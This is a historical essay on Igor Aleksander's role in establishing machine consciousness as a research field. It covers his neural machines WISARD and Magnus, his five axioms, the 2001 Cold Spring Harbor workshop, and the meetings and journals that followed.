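# Igor Aleksander's role in founding machine consciousness as a research field

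## How Aleksander came to study consciousness in machines

Researchers in machine consciousness, also called artificial consciousness, try to build or model conscious states in artefacts, and so to understand consciousness. The subject became a named research field in the early 2000s, and histories of it usually start with a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor, New York, in May 2001. Igor Aleksander, born in 1937 and for many years a professor at Imperial College London, came to the subject from electronics. He worked on artificial neurons in hardware from the mid-1960s and built a machine that recognised faces in the early 1980s. From the early 1990s he developed neural models that he was willing to call artificially conscious.

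### The ideas he had to work with

Phenomenal consciousness is felt experience, such as what it is like to see red or hear a melody. In 1995 the philosopher Ned Block distinguished it from access consciousness, which is the availability of information for reasoning, report and decision (Elamrani, 2025, *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness*). The argument is over whether machines can have felt experience, since few people doubt that they can make information available in this way.

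The hard problem is David Chalmers's name for the question of why physical or computational processes come with felt experience. A complete account of how a brain stores memories, directs attention and produces speech would solve what he calls the "easy" problem, but it would not explain why any of this feels like something. In *Modeling Consciousness in Virtual Computational Machines*, Aleksander (2007) took Chalmers as his starting point, partly because Chalmers had speculated that a science of information might offer a way to approach the problem.

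Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, whatever it is made of. On this view, pain is whatever state is caused by injury and causes wincing and avoidance. Neurons can fill that role, and perhaps circuits can too. In his best-known objection, Block imagined a hundred billion people with radios, each playing the part of one neuron, so that together they copy the organisation of a brain. He found it implausible that the crowd as a whole would feel anything. A functionalist can reply that a heap of cells seems just as unlikely to feel anything until one knows what it does.

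That dispute is still open. In a 2026 *Nature* article, Anil Seth, Block and Giulio Tononi called consciousness in AI "extraordinarily unlikely", at least on today's digital hardware. In *Could AI become conscious?* (2026), the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell agreed with them about current systems but not about future ones. In *Unconscious by default?* (2026), Steve Fleming doubted flat statements on either side.

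Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars published in 1988, is more of a mechanism. Many unconscious processes compete to enter a shared workspace, which broadcasts the winner's content to all the others. For Baars, this broadcast is the conscious event. Engineers can draw the theory as a block diagram, which probably explains some of its appeal to them. The theory does not by itself explain why a broadcast should be felt.

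### From pattern recognition to Magnus

Aleksander arrived in Britain in the late 1950s hoping to do research under Colin Cherry, a communication theorist at Imperial College. He went into industry instead and took a doctorate in computer logic at Queen Mary College. He taught there, at Kent and at Brunel before moving in 1984 to Imperial, where he held the Gabor chair of Neural Systems Engineering from 1988 to 2002. In *Master of the thinking machines*, an extract from a BBC radio interview, he told Barbara Myers that classical computer design had not excited him much, so he went looking for other forms of computing and found neural networks.

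Aleksander's best-known machine is WISARD, which he and his colleagues John Stonham, Bruce Wilkie and Eric Conant completed at Brunel in 1981. It used ordinary memory chips as neurons. Each chip stored a sample of the camera image, and the machine recognised faces by comparing new images with the stored samples. *WISARD* (Aleksander, Thomas and Bowden, 1984) describes the industrial version, which a company in Wokingham made under licence. Frank Rosenblatt's team had built dedicated Perceptron hardware long before WISARD (Guinness World Records, *First artificial neural network*), so the biographical notes that sometimes call WISARD the world's first neural pattern recogniser overstate the case. The Science Museum Group's *CRS WISARD and key* more cautiously calls it "one of the world's first applications".

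Neural networks were then so out of favour that the team avoided the term. Aleksander told Myers that people saw them as "a lunatic fringe activity", and that he and his colleagues sold WISARD as an "adaptive pattern recogniser". He also told Myers that when a BBC journalist asked whether WISARD could recognise faces, he said never, and that a student who overheard then made it do so.

In Moore's *Igor Aleksander*, an interview for the magazine *Philosophy Now*, Aleksander recalled that he had always been against discussing consciousness in technological terms, because it seemed to belong to humans and biology. By his account, an interviewer then suggested that one of his systems, which created internal representations of an outside world, could count as conscious. He replied that this was "absolute rubbish". His earlier system WISARD had no internal representations, so the interviewer was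 probably referring to the work that followed it, around the start of the 1990s.

By 1992 Aleksander was treating machine consciousness seriously in public. In *Models Consciousness*, the slides of a conference tutorial, Aleksander (2004) traced his route into the subject back to that year's Colin Cherry Memorial Lecture, named after the man he had once hoped to study under, and spoke of "11 years of agonising" over whether machine consciousness was possible. Other neural network researchers were considering similar questions. The first issue of the journal *Neural Network World* (1991) had carried an article by J. G. Taylor on whether neural networks could ever think and another by Koruga on neurocomputing and consciousness.

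Magnus, short for Multiple Automata of General Neural Units, made the question concrete. If someone showed WISARD a face and typed in the name Fred, it could return the name the next time it was shown the face, but it could not be asked what Fred looked like. Magnus could answer that question because its designers connected its neurons to one another as well as to the input. During training, a procedure that Aleksander called iconic learning copied some or all of the input pattern into the neurons, as his later collaborator David Gamez (2014) explains. The feedback connections could then maintain the pattern after the input had gone, and a screen could display it.

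Magnus had about a million artificial neurons with some hundred inputs each. Aleksander estimated that the brain has ten thousand times as many neurons, each with 6,000 to 7,000 inputs. He reported that, when asked to name and visualise unfamiliar objects, the network combined what it had learned about colours, shapes and words, and that words alone could call up an image. Times Higher Education's *Brainy Magnus sees a few of the options* (1997) describes another experiment, in which he offered the system food or drink. It always chose the drink when thirsty, and chose unpredictably when neither hungry nor thirsty. Aleksander saw in this the beginnings of something like free will. The experiment gives no reason to call it will, since a random number generator can easily choose unpredictably between options of equal value.

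He made a bolder claim in *The ghost in the machine* (Times Higher Education, 1994). He argued that other people's minds are private, but the whole state of Magnus is visible on a screen, so its builder can "know directly what it is like to be Magnus". The display shows what the network represents, but it can't settle the hard problem of whether there is anything it is like to be in that state. In the same article, Aleksander also took a more modest position, that "artificial consciousness" was to be an explanatory metaphor for human consciousness. He told Myers that he was comfortable with an artificially conscious system that could hold a conversation and "not have the sentience of a slug".

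In *Can machines ever be conscious?* (Aleksander and Lanier, 1996), Aleksander debated the computer scientist Jaron Lanier and raised the question that shaped his later work. Since nobody can check from outside whether a thing is conscious, he proposed asking what properties an organism, real or artificial, needs in order to decide that it is itself conscious. Critics objected that any such mechanism might be necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. He dismissed this as a mere belief, like the old belief in phlogiston, and left it to his opponents to show that neural mechanisms fall short, though he had no argument that they suffice.

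Aleksander's book *Impossible Minds*, published the same year, set out the view for general readers. Its theory had one postulate and eleven corollaries (twelve in the 1994 article). The postulate extended Francis Crick's "astonishing hypothesis", that consciousness is the product of the behaviour of neurons, to artificial neurons. The corollaries concerned how a neural automaton could have particular properties of mind, such as selfhood, will and emotion. According to the publisher, Aleksander was leading a team of twenty on artificial consciousness at Imperial.

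### Depiction and the five axioms

A postulate that neurons produce consciousness does not specify which neurons an engineer should connect to each other. Aleksander and his colleague Barry Dunmall took a first step towards specifying this with their theory of depiction, published in 2000. In 2001, Aleksander introduced five axioms at a meeting in Skövde, Sweden, and in 2003 he and Dunmall published them in a special issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. They used "axiom" loosely, to mean a formal statement of an intuitive belief, and did not claim to have a rigorous deductive system.

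Aleksander used introspection. He admitted in his 2004 slides that psychologists shun it, but he thought it good enough for developing designs. He described each thing that being conscious seems to consist of, and then asked what mechanism could support it.

| Axiom | In plain words | What a machine would need |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | I am in the middle of a world that is "out there". | Signals from eye and head movement that fix where the network stores what the sensors pick up |
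| Imagination | I can recall that world, and picture things I have never met. | Feedback connections that sustain a pattern of activity without input |
| Attention | I am conscious only of what I attend to. | Signals that steer the eye during perception, and internal ones that do the same job during imagining |
| Planning | I picture future events and choose actions to get what I want. | Learned links that lead from one stored state to the next |
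| Emotion | My emotions affect my decisions, and my decisions affect my emotions. | Structures that evaluate perceived and imagined events before the machine acts |

Presence shows best how an axiom turns into a design requirement. Suppose a cup stands 10 degrees to the left of someone who is looking straight ahead. Its image falls 10 degrees off the centre of the retina. If the eyes now turn 10 degrees to the left, the image of the cup moves to the centre, although the cup has stayed where it was. A network that stored only retinal images would represent a world that jumped at every glance, and it does not feel like that to look around a room. So the signals that move the eye must index what the network stores. In the simplest case the index is a sum:

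position in the world = direction of gaze + position on the retina

If leftward angles are negative, the cup is at 0 + (−10) = −10 degrees before the movement and −10 + 0 = −10 degrees after it. The same cells represent it both times, so the represented world stays still. Aleksander called this "locking" and called a representation that has it "depictive".

He also had evidence that brains do something similar. His slides cite thirteen papers, most of which report recordings from the visual and parietal cortex in which gaze direction, or head or arm position, affects how cells respond. These findings support the claim that locking is a real feature of biological vision, but they are weaker support for the claim that locking has to do with consciousness. Hardly anyone thinks a phone feels present in a scene, even though it also assigns each shot a place in a stable scene when it uses its motion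 sensor to stitch a panorama.

Aleksander seems to have seen the difficulty. In his 2004 slides he called the five axioms an apparently necessary set, and added that a sufficient set "may be very large and investigator dependent". He was more cautious here than in 1996, when he had brushed aside talk of necessary and insufficient conditions. The positions are compatible, strictly speaking, since one can hold that neural mechanisms suffice for consciousness and doubt that these five do. But letting the set depend on the investigator is a large concession for a programme meant to yield tests, because two laboratories with different lists could reach different verdicts on the same robot.

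The models also did not yet satisfy all the axioms. By Aleksander's own count, a mobile robot of 2002 satisfied those of presence, imagination and attention and half of the one on planning, while emotion was still to be addressed. The list also changed. In *Machine consciousness* (2014), an essay for the robotics site Robohub, he described the fifth item as the capacity to decide what actions to take and did not mention emotion in it. Other researchers still found the axioms usable. Gamez (2008), a doctoral thesis on machine consciousness, treated them as one of three theories, alongside information integration and the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's constraints.

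### Others at work before 2001

Baars had published his theory four years before the Cherry lecture, and by the late 1990s Stan Franklin, a computer scientist at the University of Memphis, had implemented it in software. Franklin built the Intelligent Distribution Agent, or IDA, to do the work of the US Navy staff who assign sailors to new postings. IDA corresponded with sailors by email, and its processes competed for a global workspace as Baars had described. Franklin and Arthur Graesser published it in 1999 as a software model of consciousness.

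IDA was a working system that did a practical job, unlike Magnus. It was also conventional code, and Aleksander had argued in 1994 that consciousness would not be found in such programs because they were isolated simulations of behaviour. Franklin did not claim to have explained sensations. In the Robohub essay, Aleksander wrote that he still doubted that human-like cognitive processes amount to experiencing consciousness as humans do, a doubt that applies about equally to his own axioms and to IDA.

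The journal *Neural Networks* also published such work. One 1997 issue contained both Aleksander and his team's paper on "conscious and neural cognizers" and a neural version of the global workspace by James Newman, Baars and Sung-Bae Cho.

### What founding a field can mean

By 2001 there were theories, programs and papers, from people who mostly worked apart. Turning such work into a field is partly a social process. For artificial intelligence, much of that process happened at once, when the Dartmouth summer project of 1956 brought researchers together and named their subject. The science of consciousness came together more gradually in the 1990s, and Elamrani describes how it consolidated through regular conferences, a scholarly association and new journals.

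A person can therefore help to found a field in several ways, and may succeed at one without succeeding at the others. They can bring people together, which means choosing whom to invite and finding a room and the money for it. They can also establish a name that others adopt, set questions that rivals feel obliged to answer, create journals or special issues for the answers, or win grants that pay for the next generation of researchers. Organising a meeting is a stronger contribution than speaking at it. When judging who contributed, the meeting's programme is better evidence than a later account.

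Before 2001 Aleksander had a team, several working models and a question that other researchers could take up. He also had a name for the subject, "artificial consciousness", though "machine consciousness" would come to be used as well. His own list of the field's conferences begins with the one at Cold Spring Harbor.

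## The 2001 workshop at Cold Spring Harbor

Aleksander spoke at the workshop "Can a machine be conscious?", held from 13 to 16 May 2001 at the Banbury Center, a Long Island estate where Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory holds small scientific meetings. The Swartz Foundation, which mostly supports brain research, funded the workshop. The organizers were the neuroscientist Christof Koch and the computer scientist Rodney Goodman, both of the California Institute of Technology; the philosopher David Chalmers; the roboticist Owen Holland; and Jerry Swartz, who had established the foundation in 1994.

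The organisers called the meeting more to discuss brains than machines. In Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *2001 Annual Report* (2001), the Banbury Center's director, Jan Witkowski, wrote that neuroscientists had gathered much new data and that the organisers thought it was time to discuss what these data meant for classic ideas about consciousness. Thinking about how to build a conscious machine was a way to focus that discussion. Witkowski listed the workshop under neuroscience, beside a meeting on maps in the cortex. The year before, Koch and Anthony Zador had run a Banbury meeting on animal models of attention and consciousness. Swartz money also paid for that meeting, according to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *2000 Annual Report* (2000).

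### The programme

The Swartz Foundation's *Can a Machine Be Conscious?* (2001) lists nineteen talks in five sessions. The laboratory printed nearly the same programme, though the two versions differ on whether Koch or Swartz chaired the opening session. In *Banbury Bound, or Can a machine be conscious?* (2001), an editorial for an AI journal, the speaker Eric Dietrich counted four philosophers, ten or eleven neuroscientists and psychologists, and six or seven AI researchers, computer scientists and engineers.

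The philosophers were Chalmers, Ned Block, Andy Clark and Dietrich. The brain and mind scientists who spoke included Koch, Giulio Tononi, Edmund Rolls, Melvyn Goodale, Chris Frith, Susan Blackmore, Stanislas Dehaene, Axel Cleeremans and Bernard Baars. Besides Aleksander, the people who built things included Stan Franklin, Goodman, Holland, Luc Steels, Demetri Psaltis and Jeff Hawkins, then at the handheld computer company Handspring.

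Aleksander gave one of the nineteen talks, "Robot-usable models of visual consciousness", in the third session, which Chalmers chaired. Block and Dietrich gave philosophical talks before him, and Goodman and Holland followed. The title of his talk fits the theory of depiction that he and Dunmall had published the year before. If any theory dominated the programme, it was the global workspace. Baars spoke on the theory itself, Franklin on his software version and Dehaene on a neural version.

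The talk after Aleksander's contained the most concrete plan for building something. In *(Autonomous robots) + (Dynamic environment) + (Intelligent control) = Consciousness?*, Holland and Goodman began by observing that the animals people suspect of being conscious tend to be those they consider intelligent. In engineering, the most intelligent kind of controller builds a model of its surroundings, uses it to predict what will happen, and adapts it as it goes. They reasoned that something in the structure of such a controller might allow a system to be conscious.

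Holland and Goodman proposed starting with a simple robot that had a simple mission in a simple environment. The experimenters would then make the environment harder in stages, each time giving the robot more power to build and use models. Throughout, they would monitor the robot's internal models for functions and malfunctions characteristic of conscious phenomena. Holland and Goodman expected that at some point the robot's world model would split into two linked models, one of the world and one of the robot itself. A split might help because the robot needs some of the same facts about itself in different places, such as its own width when judging whether it can pass through a doorway. They speculated that the self model would be "a conscious entity".

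By May 2001 they had carried out only a preliminary study, in which a simple robot managed its mission with very simple models. An advantage of the plan was that anyone watching the robot's internals could see whether the split occurred, but this would not show whether the self model was conscious. The telltale malfunctions would count as evidence of consciousness only for someone who already believed that such malfunctions accompany it in a robot as they do in a person.

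Tononi approached the same problem from the brain in *Recipes for machine consciousness*. He asked what ingredients should go into a conscious machine, and proposed integrated information. He reasoned that each conscious state carries a great deal of information because it is one of billions of possible states, and that it is also a whole that cannot be divided into independent parts. His main evidence was that a person can lose the whole cerebellum without much change in conscious experience, even though it has an estimated 50 billion neurons, against 30 billion in the cortex and thalamus together. So the number of neurons can't be what matters. He predicted that integrated information would also fall in dreamless sleep, when the cortex and thalamus are about as active as in waking but their activity is highly synchronised.

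To measure integration, Tononi divided sets of elements in two and calculated how much information the parts could exchange. He could compute this number for a brain or a simulated circuit, while Aleksander's introspective approach provided no such measure. The number would help identify a conscious machine only if the theory behind it were right, and Tononi said the theory still had to be tested.

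Franklin acknowledged this difficulty in the title of his talk, where he said that his group had a conscious software agent running and added, "How conscious is it? I don't know." The agent, IDA, had all the mechanisms that global workspace theory prescribes, but in *"Conscious" Software Agents* Franklin asked how anyone would support or deny the claim that it was truly conscious, and left the question open.

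The same question came up in discussion after the last talk. Psaltis and Koch had described a way of controlling complex systems in real time by concentrating on a small region of interest instead of searching for the best overall solution. One of their examples was a program for Desert Survival, a game in which players use camels to capture oases. The program planned its moves inside an "awareness window" that covered part of the board. It often lost when the window was too small, because it left out most of what mattered, and it missed its turns when the window was too large, because the calculations took too long.

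Clark then asked Psaltis whether the computer was conscious because it used the awareness window. By Dietrich's account, Psaltis said no, or not yet, because integration was still needed. Koch suggested that the first conscious computer might not differ dramatically from its predecessors, just as the first conscious animal had not. Dietrich rejected this in his editorial, arguing that consciousness is all or nothing, so the first conscious computer would differ from earlier ones roughly as people differ from rocks. Not everyone at the workshop agreed that consciousness is all or nothing, since Cleeremans had given a talk on it as a graded phenomenon. Even if it is all or nothing, Koch could still be right if he meant the machine's design, because a small change in design could produce a large change in what, if anything, the machine feels.

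### Three accounts of the outcome

The workshop's best-known result is a vote. Holland (2003), in *Editorial Introduction*, recalled that after around twenty people had spent three days in short presentations and long discussions, Koch asked who would now answer "yes" to the workshop's question. To everyone's astonishment, all but one raised their hands. Holland thought the participants understood this to mean that the idea of machine consciousness had gone from "an interesting philosophical diversion to a real possibility".

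Holland also admitted that nobody had asked the question at the start, so the vote isn't evidence that the workshop changed anyone's mind. Some speakers clearly arrived with an answer. Dietrich had called his talk "Can a machine be conscious? Sure, but it won't help." The organisers had invited people willing to spend three days on the subject, so the show of hands is weak evidence of what neuroscientists or philosophers in general believed in 2001.

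It is also unclear what the voters were agreeing to. Tononi's abstract describes the brain as "the only machine that can surely generate consciousness", and anyone who uses the word "machine" that way can answer "yes" without having computers in mind. "Conscious" was equally ambiguous, since a voter could have meant phenomenal consciousness or only access consciousness. Aleksander wrote in 2007 that the participants had reached little agreement on precise definitions.

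Aleksander reported a different result, a sentence that everyone could accept. In his 2007 article, he wrote that the participants agreed that "no known law of nature" forbids subjective feelings in artefacts that humans design or evolve. His *Designing Conscious Systems* (2009) quotes a longer version, that "no fundamental law or principle operating in this universe" forbids them, and credits the summary to Koch, one of the organisers. Both articles cite the meeting summary on the foundation's website, where the programme also lists a summary. Since the two quotations differ, at least one is probably a paraphrase. Aleksander used the longer wording again in his 2014 essay for Robohub. Though he cited a final report by Koch there, he wrote that the "leading philosophers, neurologists, and computer scientists" at the workshop had "produced" the sentence.

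Koch's sentence is more precise than the vote in one respect. It concerns subjective feelings in artefacts, so nobody could accept it merely because brains are machines or because computers make information available. But it claims much less than a "yes" to the workshop's question, which commits the speaker to the view that some machine could be conscious. Someone can accept Koch's sentence and still think that no machine will ever feel anything, either because an undiscovered law rules it out or because feeling requires something that engineers can't supply.

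*Can Machines Be Conscious?* (Koch and Tononi, 2008) later made a similar argument, that consciousness depends only on mathematics, logic and the "imperfectly known" laws of nature, and that there is therefore no reason why a machine could not have it, "in theory, anyway". Both this argument and the 2001 vote settle little about any particular machine. Tononi and Block could have voted "yes" in 2001 and accepted the 2008 argument without contradicting the sceptical *Nature* article on AI that they co-wrote in 2026.

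Dietrich's editorial is the earliest of the three accounts, and he mentions neither the vote nor the sentence. He was struck by a problem that remained at the end of each day. Speakers proposed many processes that might cause or constitute consciousness, such as producing language, integrating information, controlling the body or thinking about one's own thoughts. But the participants could imagine a computer carrying out each of these processes without being conscious. This objection didn't apply to some other proposals, such as selfhood and awareness, but only because they were as mysterious as consciousness itself.

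Dietrich saw two possible explanations. Either nobody had yet found the right process, or someone had and nobody could recognise it. He favoured the second. He argued that conscious beings have a persistent intuition that their experience could be the same whatever the physical world were like. He called this the Cartesian intuition, after Descartes, and thought that it makes every physical explanation of consciousness unconvincing, including a correct one. If he was right, being able to imagine a process without consciousness is weak evidence that the process can occur without it, and an engineer cannot tell a correct theory from a wrong one by how convincing it seems.

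In the editorial, Dietrich answered "You bet" to the question of whether a computer can be conscious, so he may well have been among those who raised their hands. He added that nobody knew whether any computer already was conscious, and that nobody could yet test for it. His account is compatible with Holland's and Aleksander's, but it also reports that after three days the workshop had produced no mechanism that its participants could agree was sufficient, and no way of recognising success, which is what a builder would most want to know.

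### How the workshop became the field's starting point

Holland was the first of them to treat the workshop as historically important, in the 2003 editorial. It opened a special issue that also included Blackmore's (2003) *Consciousness in meme machines*, which had the same title as her Banbury talk. In it she argued that the conscious self is an illusion, and that any machine able to imitate would acquire the illusion too. Aleksander then repeated the story of the workshop for over a decade. The conference list in his 2004 tutorial slides starts with Cold Spring Harbor and leaves out the 2001 meeting in Skövde, although he had presented his own axioms there. In his 2007 article, which grew out of an entry he had submitted to the online encyclopaedia Scholarpedia, he calls the workshop "an important event in the history of this topic". He wrote the 2009 paper as a guide for people who wanted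 to join the field, and newcomers were likely to learn about the workshop from texts like these.

Aleksander's retellings contain some slips. In 2007 he gave the title as "Could Machines Be Conscious?" and named Koch, Chalmers and Goodman as the organisers, omitting Holland and Swartz. These errors look careless, since the same article credits the foundation as sponsor and praises Holland for winning the first major grant for work on a conscious robot. Aleksander never claims in these retellings to have organised the workshop, or even mentions that he spoke at it.

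He was less careful about the workshop's effects. In 2007 he wrote only that several lines of research "came into being" in the years that followed, but in 2009 he claimed a causal link, writing that the agreed sentence "gave rise to several projects". In his 2014 Robohub essay he was more moderate, writing that the workshop was part of the reason that conscious machines moved from science fiction to a sensible research programme, and that there had been notable progress both before and after it.

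The programme offers little support for the 2009 claim. Murray Shanahan, Pentti Haikonen and Antonio Chella, three of the researchers whose systems Aleksander goes on to describe in that paper, did not speak at Banbury. They may have heard about the workshop, but Aleksander offers no evidence that it prompted their work. Holland did speak there, and his later robot Cronos, which had internal models of its own body and surroundings, clearly resembles the 2001 plan. But he and Goodman already had that plan when they arrived, so the workshop at most gave Holland an early audience for it.

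The story also appears in writing by people who did not attend. In *Progress in machine consciousness*, Gamez (2008) listed ten meetings, with Cold Spring Harbor first and Skövde second, and cited the growing number of such meetings as a sign that "machine consciousness" would become the field's standard name. He was not an entirely independent source, since he worked at the University of Essex, as Holland then did, and later collaborated with Aleksander.

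His point about the name fits the programme. Two of the organisers, Chalmers and Koch, gave the first two talks, titled "Machine consciousness: Problems and prospects" and "From biological to machine consciousness", while Aleksander had been writing about "artificial consciousness" in the 1990s. The titles don't show who coined the term "machine consciousness".

The foundation returned to brain research. Its Banbury workshops from 2006 to 2008 covered cortical function, nonconscious processing and attention, so researchers who wanted to keep discussing conscious machines had to do so elsewhere.

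## The symposia and journals that followed

Researchers who wanted to continue the discussion met in Skövde, Sweden, later in 2001, where Aleksander introduced his five axioms. Meetings in Memphis, Birmingham, Turin and Antwerp followed over the next three years. The Memphis and Antwerp sessions accompanied the annual conference of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness (ASSC). The Birmingham meeting was a European Science Foundation workshop, and Exystence, a European research network, held the one in Turin.

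Sources disagree about the year of the Memphis meeting. Ron Chrisley, Rob Clowes and Steve Torrance dated it to 2002 in the *Proceedings of the Symposium on Next Generation Approaches to Machine Consciousness* (2005), from AISB, the British society for artificial intelligence and the simulation of behaviour. Aleksander dated it to 2003 in his 2004 tutorial slides and identified it as a symposium at the seventh ASSC conference. The 2003 date is almost certainly right, because the ASSC met every year and both sources put its eighth conference, in Antwerp, in 2004.

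Aleksander listed the Memphis, Birmingham, Turin and Antwerp meetings but did not mention having a role in them. His role in several other meetings is clearer.

| Meeting | Date | Aleksander's role |
|---|---|---|
| Skövde | 2001 | Introduced the five axioms |
| Memphis, with the seventh ASSC conference | 2003 | Unknown |
| Birmingham | September 2003 | Unknown |
| Turin | 2003 | Unknown |
| Antwerp, with the eighth ASSC conference | 2004 | Unknown |
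| Brain Inspired Cognitive Systems, Stirling | 2004 | Gave a tutorial on the field |
| AISB, Hatfield | April 2005 | Sat on the programme committee and co-wrote a paper |
| Nokia Research Center, Helsinki | August 2008 | Gave the introductory speech |
| AISB, York | April 2011 | Presented a paper with Mike Beaton |

At Stirling, Aleksander also publicised the field's funding. He reported in his slides that the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder, had awarded about £500,000 to Owen Holland at the University of Essex to investigate robot consciousness. He also mentioned a European Union call for proposals on architectures with "world- and self-awareness".

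### The 2005 symposium

The best documented of the early meetings is the AISB symposium of 12 and 13 April 2005 at the University of Hertfordshire, one of ten symposia in that year's AISB convention. Chrisley, Clowes and Torrance, who all worked at the University of Sussex, chaired it. The programme committee had thirteen other members, including Aleksander, Holland, Murray Shanahan and Pentti Haikonen. The chairs thanked the committee for refereeing submissions and helping to organise the event. This is the clearest evidence that Aleksander helped to run a meeting in the field, though in a supporting role.

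He also wrote the last paper in the proceedings, on a machine model of will and emotions, with Mercedes Lahnstein and Rabinder Lee. In his slides a year earlier, he had listed emotion and plan selection among the next things to work on, and Lahnstein and Lee among the people doing the work.

In their opening survey, the chairs described what people had called the "engineering" approach since the Birmingham meeting. Researchers in machine consciousness faced opposition from dualists, who argued that no physical account of consciousness could succeed, and from some physicalists, who defined consciousness in such biological terms that no robot could have it. The engineers replied to both that they did not claim to know how to tell whether an artefact was really conscious, and would be satisfied with a system that did the kinds of things for which a human needs consciousness.

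This meant that people who disagreed about the hard problem could still work on the same robots, though it refuted neither opponent, since a dualist can accept that a machine might behave in that way. In his own paper, Torrance separated the two ambitions more carefully by adapting John Searle's distinction between weak and strong AI. In his terms, weak machine consciousness only models conscious states, while strong machine consciousness tries to create systems that have experiences.

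The survey also contains the best testimony to Aleksander's influence. The chairs wrote that many researchers found his and Barry Dunmall's axioms "to be of assistance in guiding their research". They were well placed to know, though they were also his colleagues, since he held a visiting fellowship at Sussex. They then gave their own list of thirteen features that a conscious robot might combine, including attention, emotion and imagination, as well as some that the axioms leave out, such as responsibility and a belief that one is conscious.

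The chairs admitted that the phrase "next generation" in their title might be a misnomer, because there was no clear consensus on what the first generation had been. So four years after Cold Spring Harbor, three people at the centre of the field did not think it had an agreed founding approach, Aleksander's or anyone else's.

Other people organised most of the later meetings too. Riccardo Manzotti, who had trained in robotics at Genoa, co-organised a workshop on artificial consciousness at the University of Palermo in November 2005, according to his *CV*. In August 2008 Haikonen, who worked at Nokia, wrote the preface for a two-day workshop at the company's research centre in Helsinki. The *Nokia Workshop on Machine Consciousness Proceedings* (2008) list Aleksander's introductory speech, "Progress in Machine Consciousness: Back to Basics", before all five sessions, so the hosts evidently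 regarded him as a senior figure. Gino Yu and Ben Goertzel organised another workshop in Hong Kong in June 2009, according to *International Workshop on Machine Consciousness 2009*, an announcement on Conscious Robots, a website that followed the field.

### From meetings to print

Holland edited a special issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* on machine consciousness in 2003. At least four of its articles had authors who had spoken at Cold Spring Harbor: Aleksander, Susan Blackmore, Stan Franklin, and Holland with Rodney Goodman. Aleksander's article, written with Dunmall, was about the axioms. Among the contributors who had not spoken there, Rodney Cotterill described CyberChild, a simulated infant for testing ideas about consciousness, and Aaron Sloman and Chrisley wrote about virtual machines.

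Two more collections appeared in 2007. Torrance, Clowes and Chrisley edited a second special issue of the same journal, on embodiment and imagination, themes of their symposium too. Antonio Chella, a roboticist at the University of Palermo, and Manzotti edited *Artificial Consciousness*, a book of fifteen papers. At least one of the papers, Piero Morasso's on touch and the bodily self, began as a talk in the archbishop's palace at Agrigento in Sicily.

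The editors of the special issue then asked its contributors to review the book. *Assessing Artificial Consciousness* (Aleksander, Awret and colleagues, 2008) is the resulting joint article. Each of its nine authors reviewed one or more chapters, but the article does not identify who reviewed which. Aleksander, one of the nine, also had a chapter in the book. Someone else presumably reviewed it, but that reviewer was still a close colleague in a small field.

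In that chapter, Aleksander and Helen Morton asked whether phenomenology, the study of how things seem from a first-person point of view, applies to computational models. They set two conditions. It must be possible to attribute a first-person point of view to the model, and the model must explain how the machine represents "the way things seem" in a form it can use for action. They applied these conditions to Shanahan's embodied version of the global workspace and to Aleksander's own architecture.

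The reviewer judged the enterprise "for the most part, extremely successful" but had two reservations. The minor one was about a suggestion that only weak senses prevent perfect knowledge of the world. The reviewer thought better sensors wouldn't help, because perceivers always shape what they perceive. The other concerned depiction, Aleksander's term for representing a world as "out there". The reviewer argued that to feel in the middle of such a world, one has to locate oneself "here" as well as things "there", and concluded that the axioms describe self-consciousness, which is more than simple felt experience.

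The reviewer suggested that this might be a good thing, but it could be a serious problem for Aleksander, who had called the axioms an apparently necessary set. If they require self-consciousness, an animal that feels pain but has no sense of itself as located anywhere would not satisfy them, even though it is conscious.

The reviewer was harsher on Chella's chapter. Chella had written that new robots, able to act in unfamiliar surroundings and choose their own goals, "must show some form of artificial consciousness". The reviewer replied that undergraduates build Lego robots that do such things, and nobody thinks those are conscious. Chella's example was Cicerobot, a museum guide with what he called a "conscious perception loop". The reviewer saw only an ordinary flow of data in the diagram and thought it should just be called a "perception loop". The engineering seemed competent, but giving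 standard processes loaded philosophical names did not give them the properties those names imply.

The objection to Chella also applies to Aleksander. He used "imagination" for a network whose feedback connections sustain a pattern without input, and a critic could ask what the word adds to "feedback". But he had at least said which feature of experience each mechanism was supposed to support, so critics could argue about whether it did.

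Reviewers of other chapters had similar doubts. One asked why a complex thermostat could not implement John Taylor's model of attention. Another noticed that the conscious controller proposed by Ricardo Sanz and his colleagues was almost identical to an agent in a 1991 AI paper, whose author had not called it conscious. Both objections are versions of the difficulty Eric Dietrich had reported from Cold Spring Harbor.

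Manzotti claimed in his chapter to dissolve the problem of phenomenal consciousness. He proposed that we stop believing in things that exist on their own and think of the world as made of processes. Experience would then be identical with those processes. The reviewer objected that philosophy works by argument and not "by legislation", and that one could settle any dispute this way, by telling everybody to drop a belief.

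Holland's chapter, written with Rob Knight and Richard Newcombe, described what had become of his plans for a conscious robot. Their robot CRONOS had a body modelled on human anatomy, and a second system, SIMNOS, simulated the robot and its surroundings with software designed for computer games. They suggested that consciousness emerges from an agent's self-representation as this interacts with its representation of the world. They did not claim that CRONOS was conscious. The reviewer expected the chapter to encourage supporters and leave sceptics unconvinced.

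In 2001, Holland and Goodman had expected a robot's self model to develop by itself. The engineers instead gave CRONOS a self model, SIMNOS. Researchers could therefore use CRONOS to study what a robot does with a self model, but it was a poor test of whether one would develop by itself.

### The *International Journal of Machine Consciousness*

The field got its own journal in June 2009, when World Scientific published the first issue of the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness* (IJMC), with Chella as founding editor-in-chief. The launch notice, Conscious Robots' *International Journal of Machine Consciousness*, said the journal would give "unity and visibility" to research scattered across many unrelated journals. Each issue was to mix provocative theories with testable models because the topic was controversial.

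Aleksander wrote the opening article, nine pages on the potential impact of machine consciousness in science and engineering. Conscious Robots' *First Issue of the IJMC* lists Taylor second and Bernard Baars and Franklin third. Since this order is not alphabetical, Chella probably chose to begin with Aleksander. The article's title names science and engineering, which match the two aims Aleksander had given in 2004 for building conscious machines. For engineering, he wanted machines with the competence that consciousness gives living organisms, and his example was a robot exploring Mars on its own. For science, he wanted to explore what it is to be conscious "with engineering clarity".

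The first issue also shows how small the group of researchers was. In it, Chella reviewed a book by Aleksander and published a manifesto for robotics with Manzotti. In the same issue, Anil Seth took a more cautious view in an article on the strength of "weak" artificial consciousness.

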